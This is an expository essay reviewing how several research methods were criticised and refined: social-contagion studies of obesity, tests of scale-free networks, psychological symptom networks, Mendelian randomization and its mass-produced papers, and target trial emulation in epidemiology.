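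A node is a thing in the network, such as a person, and an edge is a connection between two nodes, such as a friendship. Centrality scores measure how important a node's position is. The simplest is degree, the number of edges a node has. Closeness is high if a node can reach the others in few steps, and betweenness is high if many of the shortest routes between other nodes pass through it.

Sociologists can usually observe the edges in a network, for instance by asking people to name their friends. A psychologist who draws a network of symptoms has to estimate the edges from correlations between questionnaire answers. Whether two people are friends doesn't depend on who else takes part in the study, but an edge between insomnia and fatigue may disappear when the psychologist adds a question about worry. Estimated edges also have sampling error, which carries over into any centrality score.

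### Does obesity spread between friends?

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. Its staff wrote down each person's relatives and at least one close friend so they could keep track of participants. In *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, Christakis and Fowler (2007) used these tracking sheets to build a network of 12,067 people covering 1971 to 2003.

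"The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years" (Christakis and Fowler, 2007) found that obese people were clustered in the network it studied. It compared this network with a null model that had the same connections but assigned obesity at random. The risk of obesity among people directly connected to an obese person was about 45% higher in the real network than in the null model. It was about 20% higher at two steps and 10% higher at three.

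Friends might be alike because they influence each other, because they share an environment, or because similar people become friends, which sociologists call homophily. To separate these explanations, Christakis and Fowler used a regression to predict whether a person was obese at one examination. The predictors were the person's age, sex, education and earlier obesity, and the friend's obesity at the earlier and current examinations. They included the friend's earlier obesity to account for homophily, so that the friend's current obesity would measure influence.

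Christakis and Fowler found that a person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57% if someone they had named as a friend became obese (95% confidence interval 6 to 123%). The increase was 40% for siblings, 37% for spouses and zero for neighbors. It was 171% (59 to 326%) if both friends had named each other, but there was no detectable effect on a person who was named as a friend and did not name the other in return. They took this asymmetry as evidence of influence, because a shared cause, such as a new fast-food restaurant, should affect both friends regardless of who named whom. The argument is clever, but the intervals are wide and overlap, and the main cohort averaged only 0.7 friendships per person.

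As a negative control, Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher applied the same kind of regression to acne, headaches and height in American adolescents, assuming that none of these spreads between friends. Having a friend with acne was associated with 62% higher odds of acne, and having a friend with headaches with 47% higher odds of headaches, although both confidence intervals included no effect. Each extra inch of a friend's height was associated with an extra 0.18 inches of one's own (0.15 to 0.26). All three effects shrank and lost significance once Cohen-Cole and Fletcher controlled for environment. These results come from their abstract, as reprinted in Bakadesuyo's *Why you might want to ignore everything I post on this blog*.

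Christakis and Fowler (2011) replied in *Social Contagion Theory* that the acne and headache results were not significant at the usual 5% level and that all three effects, including the one on height, were small. They added that the effects might be real, because the adolescents reported their own symptoms and height, friends share acne treatments, and smoking and diet affect growth.

They are right about significance for acne and headaches, but the interval for height is well above zero. The height effect doesn't look small either. In *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks*, Fowler and Christakis (2008) analyzed body mass index in the same survey of adolescents and got a coefficient of 0.033. The coefficient for height is 0.18, though the comparison is rough because the two analyses differ in their details. If even height can be contagious, it is hard to think of an outcome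 that could serve as a negative control. Researchers should agree on what counts as a known absence of contagion before they run a negative control.

A better defense of Christakis and Fowler comes from Tyler VanderWeele, who calculated how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain away each result. The effects for obesity and quitting smoking were reasonably robust, those for happiness and loneliness less so, and those for acne, headaches and height were easy to explain away. Combining a regression with this check can therefore distinguish some plausible claims from implausible ones. But readers sometimes mistake a negative control for a real finding. *A Review of Advancement on Influencing Factors of Acne* cites Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, who used acne as a negative control, as having found that a friend's acne raises a person's odds of acne.

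### Why more data of the same kind would not settle it

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that the problem goes deeper than one regression. Suppose Ian and Joey each have a hidden trait, such as a liking for risk, which affects both whom they befriend and what they do later. The argument then runs as follows:

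1. Joey's past behavior carries information about Joey's trait.
2. Ian and Joey are friends, so Joey's trait carries information about Ian's.
3. Ian's trait affects Ian's future behavior.

Joey's past behavior therefore predicts Ian's future behavior even if neither influences the other. Controlling for Ian's own past behavior doesn't remove this correlation, because past behavior only partly reveals the trait. Influence is thus not identifiable from such data, in the sense used in the first section.

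*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who both gain weight because of their injuries. Their earlier weights would not reveal this shared cause.

Shalizi and Thomas also tested the argument from asymmetry. They simulated 400 people with a hidden trait and let similar people become acquainted. Each person named one acquaintance as a friend, with a preference for people near the middle of the trait. The trait drove an outcome over time, and nobody influenced anybody else. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the regression still gave a larger effect of the named friend on the namer than the reverse, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

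For this to happen, people named as friends must differ systematically in some trait from those who name them, and the trait must relate to the outcome differently at different levels of the trait. Christakis and Fowler doubt that real friendships meet these conditions to any large extent. They cite a simulation by Iwashyna and colleagues in which people chose friends on an unobserved characteristic and the regression still detected influence accurately. Both simulations can be right, since a regression may work well under many conditions, but friendship records alone can't establish which conditions produced them.

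Christakis and Fowler call it "nihilistic" to reject all causal claims from observational data. Shalizi and Thomas don't go that far, and show that influence becomes identifiable if researchers measure everything about the hidden trait that affects friendship, or everything about it that affects the outcome. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* describes such measurement as generally impossible without extensive control over data collection and very rich, expensive data.

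Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides who is exposed to what. Christakis and Fowler cite their own laboratory games, in which cooperation spread to three degrees of separation, and a randomized trial with 61 million Facebook users. These experiments are good evidence that people influence each other's cooperation and political participation, but they are not evidence about obesity.

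Criticism was slow to reach the doctors who had read the original paper. Cafe Hayek's *the obesity epidemic* (2011) quotes Lyons, who submitted a statistical critique of the obesity study to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published it. The journal rejected the critique without peer review and declined to give a reason. The *BMJ* also rejected it without review and suggested a more specialist journal. One critic's account can't establish a pattern, but statisticians' objections do little to help an adopting field if only statisticians read them.

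### Are most real networks scale-free?

The dispute over scale-free networks avoids the problem of hidden traits because researchers mostly observe the edges. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that the degrees in three very different networks followed a power law, meaning that the share of nodes with degree $k$ is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 2.5, nodes with ten times as many edges are about 316 times rarer. Such a network is called scale-free because this ratio is the same whether one compares degrees of 10 and 100 or of 1,000 and 10,000.

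The claim had practical consequences because, according to a well-known result in epidemic modeling, a disease can reach a large part of an infinite scale-free network with an exponent below 3, however weakly it spreads. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, recalls that within a few years many papers announced new scale-free networks. Researchers typically plotted the degrees on logarithmic axes and called the result a power law if it looked straight enough. But other distributions can also look nearly straight, especially the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve.

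Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 networks from biology, technology, transport, social life and information systems. For each one, they found the minimum degree above which a power law fit best and checked whether the fit was statistically plausible. They then compared it with four other distributions on the same nodes. Researchers had used "scale-free" in many senses, so they sorted the networks into several overlapping categories. (Some datasets produce more than one graph, and most categories require only half of them to pass.)

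| Category | Requirement | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Super-weak | No alternative fits better than a power law | 46% |
| Weakest | A power law is statistically plausible | 29% |
| Weak | As weakest, and the power law covers at least 50 nodes | 19% |
| Strong | As weak and super-weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 | 10% |
| Strongest | As strong, for nearly all of a dataset's graphs | 4% |
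| Not scale-free | Neither super-weak nor weakest | 49% |

The log-normal fit better than the power law in 48% of networks and worse in 12%, with the rest inconclusive. This result is more damaging than the 4% figure because it doesn't depend on a strict definition. The comparison also favored power laws, since it used only the part of the data that a power law fit best.

In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) had already objected to the preprint, arguing that no real network should be expected to follow a pure power law. They allow the share of nodes with degree $k$ to be $\ell(k)k^{-\gamma}$, where $\ell$ is any function that changes very slowly at high degrees, such as a logarithm. In preferential attachment, the standard model of how scale-free networks grow, new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many edges. Even this model produces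 a power law only in the looser sense.

They applied three estimators of the exponent $\gamma$ to 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes each, and called a network power-law if all three estimates were below 5. Of the undirected networks, 49% qualified. Of the directed networks, in which edges run one way, 24% qualified for both incoming and outgoing edges, and 82% for at least one.

Most of the gap between 4% and 49% probably comes from the definitions. A network with an exponent of 4.5 can qualify as scale-free under the looser one, although it has none of the properties that made exponents below 3 interesting. Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that, under this definition, no test on a finite network can refute the claim that it is scale-free, because the function $\ell$ can take any shape up to any finite degree.

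Holme thinks the two sides are studying different things. Some network scientists use "scale-free" for an ideal that a growing network would approach as its size goes to infinity, and others use it for a statistical pattern in the network they have. Holme suggests keeping both ideas under separate names, which seems right. But a doctor planning vaccinations has a finite network, so for that purpose it is more useful to ask, as Broido and Clauset do, whether real networks show the statistical pattern.

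Their exact percentages are less trustworthy than their general result. In *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence* (2020), van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which every network has two layers and only one is scale-free. The share of networks classified as scale-free is then 100% if the rule requires at least half of a network's layers to be scale-free, and 0% if it requires more than half.

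Fitted exponents can also depend on choices in the fitting procedure. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, studied a related procedure that can keep some of the nodes tied at the minimum degree and drop the rest. In 9.9% of fits to 3,440 sets of degrees from the same collection, the number of tied nodes kept determined whether the exponent was above or below 3. In a network of physics coauthors, the exponent was about 7 when the procedure searched the whole network for a cutoff and about 4 when it searched a narrower range. Broido and Clauset always kept tied nodes together, so their fits avoid this particular problem.

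### Networks of symptoms

Psychiatrists have traditionally treated symptoms as signs of an underlying disorder, as a cough is a sign of pneumonia. Network theorists propose that the symptoms cause each other and that the disorder is the resulting tangle. Insomnia causes fatigue, fatigue causes poor concentration, and so on. If so, therapists should perhaps treat the most central symptom first. To estimate such a network, psychologists usually follow these steps:

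1. Ask many people to rate their symptoms, and calculate the correlation between every pair.
2. Find a matrix $K$ that describes how each pair of symptoms is related once all the others are held constant. The graphical lasso, a standard method, picks the $K$ that maximizes $\log\det K - \operatorname{tr}(SK) - \lambda\sum_{i \neq j}|k_{ij}|$, where $S$ is the matrix from step 1. The first two terms reward a good fit. The last one penalizes edges, so weak ones shrink to exactly zero.
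3. Choose the size of the penalty, $\lambda$, with a formula that trades fit against the number of edges.
4. Convert each entry of $K$ into a partial correlation, $-k_{ij}/\sqrt{k_{ii}k_{jj}}$, and draw an edge wherever it isn't zero.
5. Calculate the centrality of each symptom.

Suppose insomnia and fatigue correlate at 0.6, fatigue and poor concentration at 0.6, and insomnia and poor concentration at 0.36. The partial correlation between insomnia and poor concentration is then zero, because fatigue accounts for their entire correlation, and the network correctly shows no edge between them. But the numbers would be the same whether insomnia caused fatigue and fatigue caused poor concentration, the chain ran in the opposite direction, or fatigue caused both of the others.

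Holding a symptom constant can also create an edge between two unrelated symptoms. If pain and worry are unrelated but each correlates at 0.5 with fatigue because both cause it, their partial correlation is −0.33. Among tired people, those who aren't in pain are more likely to be worried than those who are. In Shalizi and Thomas's analysis, looking only at pairs of friends links the friends' hidden traits in a similar way. The rival theory, that the symptoms share a hidden common cause, also remains possible. *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* cites a proof that the two kinds of model are statistically equivalent, and recommends using network plots to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

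Sampling error adds to the difficulty. In *Network analysis*, Hevey (2018) teaches the method to health psychologists with an example of 200 people. A network of 20 symptoms has 190 possible edges, and with 200 people an ordinary partial correlation of 0.1 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.24. Many real edges will be missing from the estimated network, and the ranking of symptoms by centrality may change from sample to sample.

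In 2017 Forbes, Wright, Markon and Krueger tested whether networks of depression and anxiety symptoms replicate. They estimated the networks in two large surveys, and in random halves of each, and concluded that the networks had limited replicability. Borsboom and colleagues reanalyzed the same data that year and concluded that the networks replicated very well. They said Forbes's team had implemented one of the models incorrectly and used debatable measures of agreement.

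They also found that the interviewers skipped most questions about depression if a person denied its core symptoms, and that the analysis treated the skipped answers as "no". This makes symptoms appear to occur together far more often than they do. Two surveys with the same skipping rule will produce similar networks partly because they share this distortion, so good replication is weak evidence that the edges are real.

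Bringmann and colleagues (2019) questioned whether centrality scores suit symptom networks. Sociologists designed closeness and betweenness for networks in which something, such as gossip or goods, travels along the edges by short routes. It isn't clear that anything travels between symptoms this way. The scores also treat nodes as distinct, though two questionnaire items may cover the same problem in different words, and as interchangeable, though suicidal thoughts and poor appetite are not. Bringmann's team considered betweenness and closeness especially unsuitable and suggested that psychologists might give up centrality altogether.

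### Stability checks and the Bayesian reanalysis

The developers of symptom networks responded to worries about sampling error with checks that users could run. *Estimating psychological networks and their accuracy* (Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried, 2017) recommends re-estimating the network on many resampled versions of the data to see how much each edge varies. Users can also drop increasing numbers of participants and check whether the centrality ranking holds. Reporting standards followed, and *A network analysis of ICD-11 complex posttraumatic stress disorder symptoms*, a study of Danish veterans, is one of the papers that adhere to them.

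These checks can change what researchers publish. *Factors affecting conspiracy theory endorsement in paranoia* drew no inferences from its preregistered network analysis because the network had low stability.

Other researchers still use much weaker safeguards. *The mediating role of college student psychological resilience* kept every correlation stronger than 0.2 as an edge. It justified its sample of 1,176 people with a power calculation for a single correlation of 0.707, which is a poor guide to whether the sample is large enough to estimate a whole network.

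In *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (2026), Huth and colleagues examined how strong the evidence for published edges is. The graphical lasso gives a zero both when two symptoms are unrelated and when the sample is too small to tell. A Bayes factor separates these cases by comparing how likely the data are with and without the edge. A large value supports the edge, a value near zero supports its absence, and a value near 1 means the data favor neither. According to the study's preprint, they reanalyzed 294 networks from 126 papers. A large proportion of the reported findings, though not necessarily false, rested on weak or inconclusive evidence. Psychologists had been interpreting both the presence and the absence of these edges as results.

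Bayes factors can also be misused. *Pre-treatment consent framing shapes how laypeople evaluate CBT* kept only edges with a Bayes factor above 10 and set the rest to zero. This guards against false edges, but it discards the distinction between evidence that an edge is absent and a lack of evidence either way, which is what makes the method useful. The study also warns readers against causal interpretations, but then calculates closeness and betweenness.

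### Which uses matured

Scale-free claims have probably matured the most, although nobody has counted how many were unsupported before and after the critiques. Researchers in other fields now use the stricter test. *Beyond scale-free networks* applied it to the spread of COVID-19, and *COVIDrugNet* applied it to networks of drugs. *Neuronal graphs* (2020) teaches the strict procedure to neuroscientists. The old assumption survives in some work, such as Lynn, Holmes and Palmer's *Emergent scale-free networks* (2024), which starts from the idea that many complex systems are thought to be scale-free.

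The test for a power law spread easily because the networks were public and free software could run it. Researchers also lost little from a negative result, because a network with a few highly connected nodes is interesting whether or not it follows a power law.

Research on contagion improved when researchers ran experiments, because no additional check could fix the observational design. Claims based on the older studies still circulate. For example, *Sex, Sport, IGF-1 and the Community Effect in Height Hypothesis* builds on them to propose that social networks affect how tall people grow.

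The calculations behind symptom networks have matured more than their interpretation. A stability check can show whether the same symptom would be most central in another sample, but not whether treating that symptom would help. *Silence and related symptoms in children and adolescents*, a study of selective mutism, still describes centrality as a symptom's relative influence on the others. *A data re-analysis confirms the value of symptom networks* (Schumacher, Kriston and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for using the networks to predict how well psychotherapy will work, which doesn't require the edges to be causes.

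Therapists also need to know whether a network estimated from a group applies to an individual patient. *The network approach to psychopathology* reports on 30 people with psychosis who were followed over time, and whose individual networks differed substantially. Positive mood and anxiety were more central in the networks of patients who relapsed, but neither difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

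## Causal inference in epidemiology: Mendelian randomization and target trials

Epidemiologists study the causes of disease, mostly by observing people whose lives they don't control. People who differ in one way usually differ in others, which is the same difficulty Christakis and Fowler faced with obesity. Someone with low vitamin D may be ill and rarely go outdoors, so a link between low vitamin D and early death doesn't show that supplements prolong life. Two fairly recent methods are meant to address this problem. Mendelian randomization uses inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment. In target trial emulation, researchers plan an observational study as if it were a clinical trial. Epidemiologists developed both methods, and clinical researchers in many fields now use them.

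### Genes as stand-ins for an exposure

A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, much as a clinical trial randomly assigns patients to get a drug. Some people inherit variants that slightly raise their LDL cholesterol for life. If LDL causes heart attacks, these people should have more of them. Heart attacks can't change a person's genes, so reverse causation is unlikely to explain such a link. Here LDL is the exposure, heart attacks are the outcome, and the variant is what statisticians call an instrument, a stand-in for the exposure.

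The method depends on three assumptions, as Williams, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Expectations for papers performing Mendelian randomization analyses*:

1. The variant is strongly associated with the exposure.
2. The variant affects the outcome only through the exposure.
3. The variant is independent of confounders, the other factors that affect the outcome.

Researchers can check the first directly. The second is a common weak point because many genes affect several traits (pleiotropy).

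The simplest estimate is a ratio, $\theta = \gamma / \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the variant's effect on the exposure, $\gamma$ is its effect on the outcome and $\theta$ is the effect of the exposure on the outcome. Suppose a hypothetical variant raises LDL by 0.1 mmol/L and the odds of a heart attack by 5.7%. The natural logarithm of 1.057 is 0.0554, so $\theta$ is 0.0554 / 0.1 = 0.554. Each extra 1 mmol/L of LDL therefore multiplies the odds of a heart attack by $e^{0.554}$, or 1.74. Hamilton, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Non-linear Mendelian randomization*, got the same figure from 296 variants in UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British volunteers.

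Pleiotropy adds a direct effect $\beta$, so $\gamma = \beta + \theta\alpha$. If 0.02 of the 0.0554 came from the variant's effect on blood pressure, the true figure would be 1.42, not 1.74. With many variants, researchers can plot each one's $\gamma$ against its $\alpha$. Variants with no direct effect should fall near a line through the origin with slope $\theta$, and variants far from it are suspect.

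In the two-sample version, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ come from different studies. Researchers need only the published results of genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which scan the genome for variants linked to a trait. They don't need data on any individual.

The method has had successes. Stender, Gellert-Kristensen and Davey Smith (2024), in *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers and misleading findings*, credit it with reproducing the benefits of statins and other LDL-lowering drugs, and with correctly predicting that raising vitamin D or HDL ("good") cholesterol would not prevent heart disease. Genetic estimates match trial results less well on the size of an effect than on its direction. The genetic estimate for LDL implies that lowering it by 1 mmol/L cuts the odds of a heart attack by 43%, while a pooled analysis of 26 drug trials found a 22% reduction in the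 odds of major vascular events. The genetic estimate is presumably larger because genes act over a lifetime, while patients take drugs for only part of one.

### One-click studies

MR-Base, a platform described in 2018, links a large collection of GWAS results to software that runs the two-sample analysis. Anyone can choose an exposure and an outcome online and get an answer in minutes. The platform is a standardized package much like those Fujimura described in cancer research. Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025) report in *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies* that MR-Base and its database had about 20,000 users in 2020 and 150,000 in 2025.

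When Yavorska and Burgess (2017) released *MendelianRandomization*, a free package for the same kind of analysis, they were already warning that such tools might lead to large numbers of speculative analyses performed "in an unprincipled way".

Stender and colleagues counted about 100 Mendelian randomization papers a year in PubMed a decade ago and more than 3,000 in 2023, and projected almost 5,000 for 2024. *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One* (Pruller, Mockridge and Vousden, 2025) reports just over 6,500 for 2024, using the Dimensions database. The two databases differ in what they include, and the PubMed figure for 2024 was projected with four months of the year left.

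Many of the new papers repeat the same analysis with a different exposure and outcome. Some come from paper mills, companies that sell quick papers to researchers who need publications, and Hemani and colleagues reproduce an advertisement from one. Nobody knows what share of the papers come from mills. Authors at Chinese institutions, many of whom are under strong pressure to publish, accounted for most of the growth. But between 2020 and 2024 the share of submissions to the *European Journal of Epidemiology* that used the method rose from 6% to 18% among British authors and from 8% to 22% among Chinese authors, so easy tools seem to have attracted researchers in both countries to a similar degree.

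Many of these papers may be redundant rather than false, since anyone can already look up most of the results online. But Hemani and colleagues inspected about 100 of the most recent papers and judged that the large majority showed signs of low quality, such as exposures and outcomes with little reason to be linked, or clear errors of method. They also found that each user of the database now runs far more searches, which could mean that people are trying many combinations and publishing the positive results. The inspection was an informal one by editors, and there is no similar inspection from 2015 to compare it with. However, a review cited by Williams and colleagues found that fewer than half of studies up to 2015 adequately examined the method's three assumptions, so the method was already often used poorly before the paper mills arrived.

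McKeigue (2025), in *Contribution of incorrect statistical methods to the excess of false-positive results*, blames faulty tests and argues that mass production would do no harm if the tests were right. In a sample of 40 papers, 30 claimed support for a causal effect. Of these, 25 used a test that assumes no variant has a direct effect on the outcome, and 27 used the weighted median test, which is supposed to tolerate some direct effects. To measure how much the weighted median varies by chance, the software should simulate new observations, but it simulates new estimates from the same observations. In McKeigue's simulations, the test produced too many false positives. MR-Base and two popular software packages contain the same error. McKeigue estimates that about 4,000 papers since 2015 have claimed causality on the basis of faulty tests.

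This fault resembles the one in fMRI software, where thousands of users relied on the same mistaken assumption. It is probably a large part of the problem, but better tests would not stop people from asking pointless questions or reporting only their positive results. They also wouldn't help if a variant's effects on the exposure and its direct effects on the outcome are related, since McKeigue's preferred test assumes they aren't.

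### Editors respond

Stender and colleagues advise editors to reject any paper that reports two-sample results without other supporting evidence, and they provide a form letter for reviewers to use. Their journal, *Lipids in Health and Disease*, was receiving about 60 two-sample papers a month.

Other journals have set conditions short of a ban:

- *PLOS One* has screened submissions since April 2024. Authors must fill in a reporting checklist, explain what their paper adds and confirm the finding in a second dataset.
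- *PLOS Genetics* almost always rejects papers that only run standard software on public data. It expects tests for pleiotropy and some complementary evidence.
- The *European Journal of Epidemiology* won't send a paper for review without a completed checklist.

The checklist is STROBE-MR, which Skrivankova, Richmond and colleagues (2021) explain in *Strengthening the reporting of observational studies in epidemiology using mendelian randomisation (STROBE-MR)*. Authors note where their paper addresses each of its 20 items. Under one item, they discuss whether a genetic difference in the exposure is equivalent to a difference produced by a drug or the environment. Hemani and colleagues find that this item quickly identifies papers whose authors never thought about the design.

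There is little evidence that the STROBE-MR reporting guideline has improved papers. *Investigating the transparency of reporting in two-sample summary data Mendelian randomization studies* (2022) found that most of 87 studies done with MR-Base were poorly reported. That review helped shape the guideline, so it can serve only as a baseline. Gibson, Spiga and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting and methodological quality of studies that use Mendelian randomisation*, searched for papers nine months after the guideline appeared, which is too soon to expect much change. In 2025, Hemani's team listed failure to use the guideline among the faults of recent papers, so publishing it was not enough.

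After *PLOS One* began screening these papers, it accepted fewer of them, and its staff issued nearly all the rejections, where academic editors had previously issued most. This shows that a journal can keep such papers out, but not that authors write better ones, and rejected papers may appear elsewhere. The checklist was introduced with the other requirements, so its separate effect is unclear. *Standardizing the reporting of Mendelian randomization studies* (Au Yeung and Gill, 2023) describes a softer policy at *BMC Medicine*, which "strongly encouraged" authors to use the checklist.

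### In defense of open tools

Hemani and colleagues defend making MR-Base public. Hemani led the work on MR-Base and so has a stake in it, but their arguments are good. In 2016, some researchers who assembled their own datasets matched the two data sources incorrectly and got invalid results. Shared, widely inspected software has probably made such errors much rarer. It also lets people without large budgets or specialist training do this work, and the number of countries producing papers rose from 45 in 2020 to 62 in 2025.

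Some of the formulaic papers may come from beginners, who need teaching more than policing. Treating all papers from China as suspect would also hurt the many Chinese researchers who do careful work, some of whom have made major contributions to the method.

A paper based entirely on public data can be worthwhile if it asks a well-motivated question and combines several kinds of genetic evidence. A rule that demands supporting evidence allows such papers, but people can game it. Some authors already pair a one-click result with a correlation from a public health survey, which adds little if the question was meaningless.

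### The vitamin D error

Experts working with individual-level data made a different mistake in leading journals. Ordinary Mendelian randomization estimates one average effect for a whole population. Vitamin D might help only people who have too little of it, and an average would hide that. So researchers wanted a non-linear version that gives separate estimates for people at different levels of exposure.

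Simply splitting people by their vitamin D level doesn't work. A person whose genes favor high vitamin D but who has a low level must have some other reason for it, such as illness. Within the low group, favorable genes and illness therefore go together, just as pain and worry became linked among tired people in the symptom networks. The "residual method" tries to avoid this as follows:

1. Predict each person's vitamin D from their genes and subtract the prediction from the measured level.
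2. Sort people into groups, often 10 or 100, by what is left over.
3. Run Mendelian randomization within each group and fit a curve to the results.

This assumes that the genes have the same effect on vitamin D in every group, but the effect was much larger in the top groups than in the bottom ones.

In 2021, Sofianopoulou and colleagues used Mendelian randomization in *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* and reported that more vitamin D might considerably benefit people with low levels. A second team reported a similar result for heart disease in the *European Heart Journal*. But in some of the 2021 analyses, the estimate was protective in every group and zero or harmful for the population as a whole. If every group benefits, the population must benefit too, and the researchers later called the result "a logical impossibility if all estimates have a causal interpretation". *The Lancet Diabetes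 & Endocrinology* retracted its paper and published a replacement that found no meaningful benefit at any vitamin D level. The *European Heart Journal* issued an expression of concern about the heart disease paper.

Hamilton and colleagues then ran negative controls on about 351,000 people in UK Biobank, using age and sex as outcomes because vitamin D can't affect them. Ordinary Mendelian randomization showed almost no effect on either, but the residual method falsely showed vitamin D increasing age in the lower groups and the likelihood of being male in the upper ones.

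The replacement paper had used a newer "doubly-ranked" method, which sorts people by their genes into many small sets, then takes the person with the lowest vitamin D from each set to form the first group, the second-lowest to form the second, and so on. For vitamin D, the exposure that had revealed the older method's fault, the new method gave mostly null results on age. For LDL, it did worse than the method it replaced. In one group, an extra 1 mmol/L of LDL appeared to make people 5.7 years older (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 9.6).

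Hamilton's team also ran a positive control. Drug trials suggest that lowering LDL helps people with high LDL somewhat more than people with low LDL, but the doubly-ranked method found the opposite. The pattern across trials could be confounded, since trials that enrolled people with high LDL may have differed in other ways, but it fits what doctors know about how cholesterol causes disease.

Defenders of the non-linear methods objected to sex as a negative control for body mass index. Weight and sex may both affect who volunteers for a study, which could link the two even if the method works properly. Wade, Timpson and colleagues (2024), who had criticized their own earlier paper on body mass index, called this a reasonable point and conceded that the term "negative control" may not have been helpful. The dispute resembles the one over whether height can spread between friends, but it matters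 less to a reader of the results here, because a method biased by who volunteers is still unreliable in a study of volunteers.

In *Widespread genetic effect heterogeneity impacts bias and power in nonlinear Mendelian randomization*, Wang and Morrison (2026) trace the failures to genes whose effect on the exposure varies from person to person. They propose a test for this variation and show that a third type of method handles it but is sometimes too imprecise to be very useful.

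Reviewers can recognize a mass-produced paper at a glance, but few could evaluate these new methods, as Stender and colleagues point out. The conclusion that vitamin D helps people who lack it was also plausible. Still, people could have noticed that the group results were inconsistent with the overall result without understanding the method, and a negative control on age would have taken little extra work. The incentives discouraged such checks. The spurious vitamin D papers received roughly ten times as many citations as the ordinary studies that found no effect, and Hemani and colleagues report that non-linear findings of this kind got into clinical guidelines. Hamilton's team adds that researchers who get an absurd curve will probably not publish it, so the published curves will look believable even if the method is broken.

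### Observational studies written as trials

Target trial emulation deals with errors that researchers introduce when they decide whom to compare and when to start follow-up. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomized trial they would run if they could, specifying the eligibility criteria, treatments, assignment method, start and end of follow-up, outcomes, and effect they want to estimate (the estimand). They then match each item as closely as their data allow. Eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up must coincide, as in a real trial.

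Hormone therapy after menopause is the standard example. In the 1980s and 1990s, several observational studies reported that women who took hormones had less coronary heart disease. In 2002 a large randomized trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found more heart disease among women assigned to estrogen and progestin. Many people blamed confounding, since women who chose hormones might already have been healthier. But the observational studies also compared women already taking hormones with women who weren't. If hormones cause heart attacks soon after women start taking them, the women who had these early heart attacks are missing from the group of current users, so that group looks healthier than it should.

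*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the sources of the original finding, as a series of trials. Each compared eligible women who had just started hormones with women who hadn't. As in a randomized trial, each woman stayed in her original group even if she later stopped or started hormones. In the first two years, women who started hormones had 1.42 times the rate of heart disease (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 2.20). Over the whole follow-up, the ratio was 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18).

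Time since menopause also mattered. The next table compares their results with those in *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, which pools the Women's Health Initiative trials, including one of estrogen alone. A ratio above 1 means more heart disease with hormones.

| Time since menopause | Nurses, analyzed as trials | Randomized trials |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) | 0.76 (0.50–1.16) |
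| 10 years or more | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) | 1.10 (0.84–1.45) at 10–19 years; 1.28 (1.03–1.58) at 20 or more |

The agreement is impressive, but people often oversimplify it. Hansford and colleagues write that Hernán's team found "a similarly increased risk" to the trial. That is true for the first two years at most, and even for that period the confidence interval includes no effect. Hernán's team attributed the remaining differences largely to length of follow-up and time since menopause. They also knew the trial's result when they designed their analysis.

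Another common error is "immortal time" bias. Suppose researchers compare lung cancer patients who have surgery within six months of diagnosis with patients who don't. Anyone who dies in the second month, while waiting for surgery, ends up in the no-surgery group, so surgery looks better than it is. One solution is to enter a copy of each patient in both groups at diagnosis and drop a copy once the patient's treatment no longer fits its group. The researchers then give extra weight to similar patients who remain. In one study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, a naive analysis suggested that treatment cut the hazard by 44%. An emulated trial gave a hazard ratio of 1.12, with an interval that included 1 (no effect), consistent with the real trial.

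Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, tested the approach more broadly, using 106 pairs of an emulation and the trial it imitated. The results correlated at 0.58 overall, and at 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation matched the trial's design more closely. These pairs serve as positive controls, and few methods in this history have had so many. The agreement probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat, because researchers who imitate a published trial can see the result they are supposed to get. The framework also does nothing about confounding, which researchers still have to measure and adjust for.

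### TARGET and the risk of ritual

A survey of 200 observational drug studies published in 2022 found that most had at least one avoidable design flaw (Hansford's two papers give the share as 70% and as over 75%). The TARGET statement of 2025 is a 21-item checklist for studies that emulate a trial. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, say its purpose is clear reporting, though it may also improve the research. *PLOS Medicine* now asks authors to follow it, according to Lumbard (2025) in *Raising the bar for causal inference*. The checklist is too new for anyone to know whether it works.

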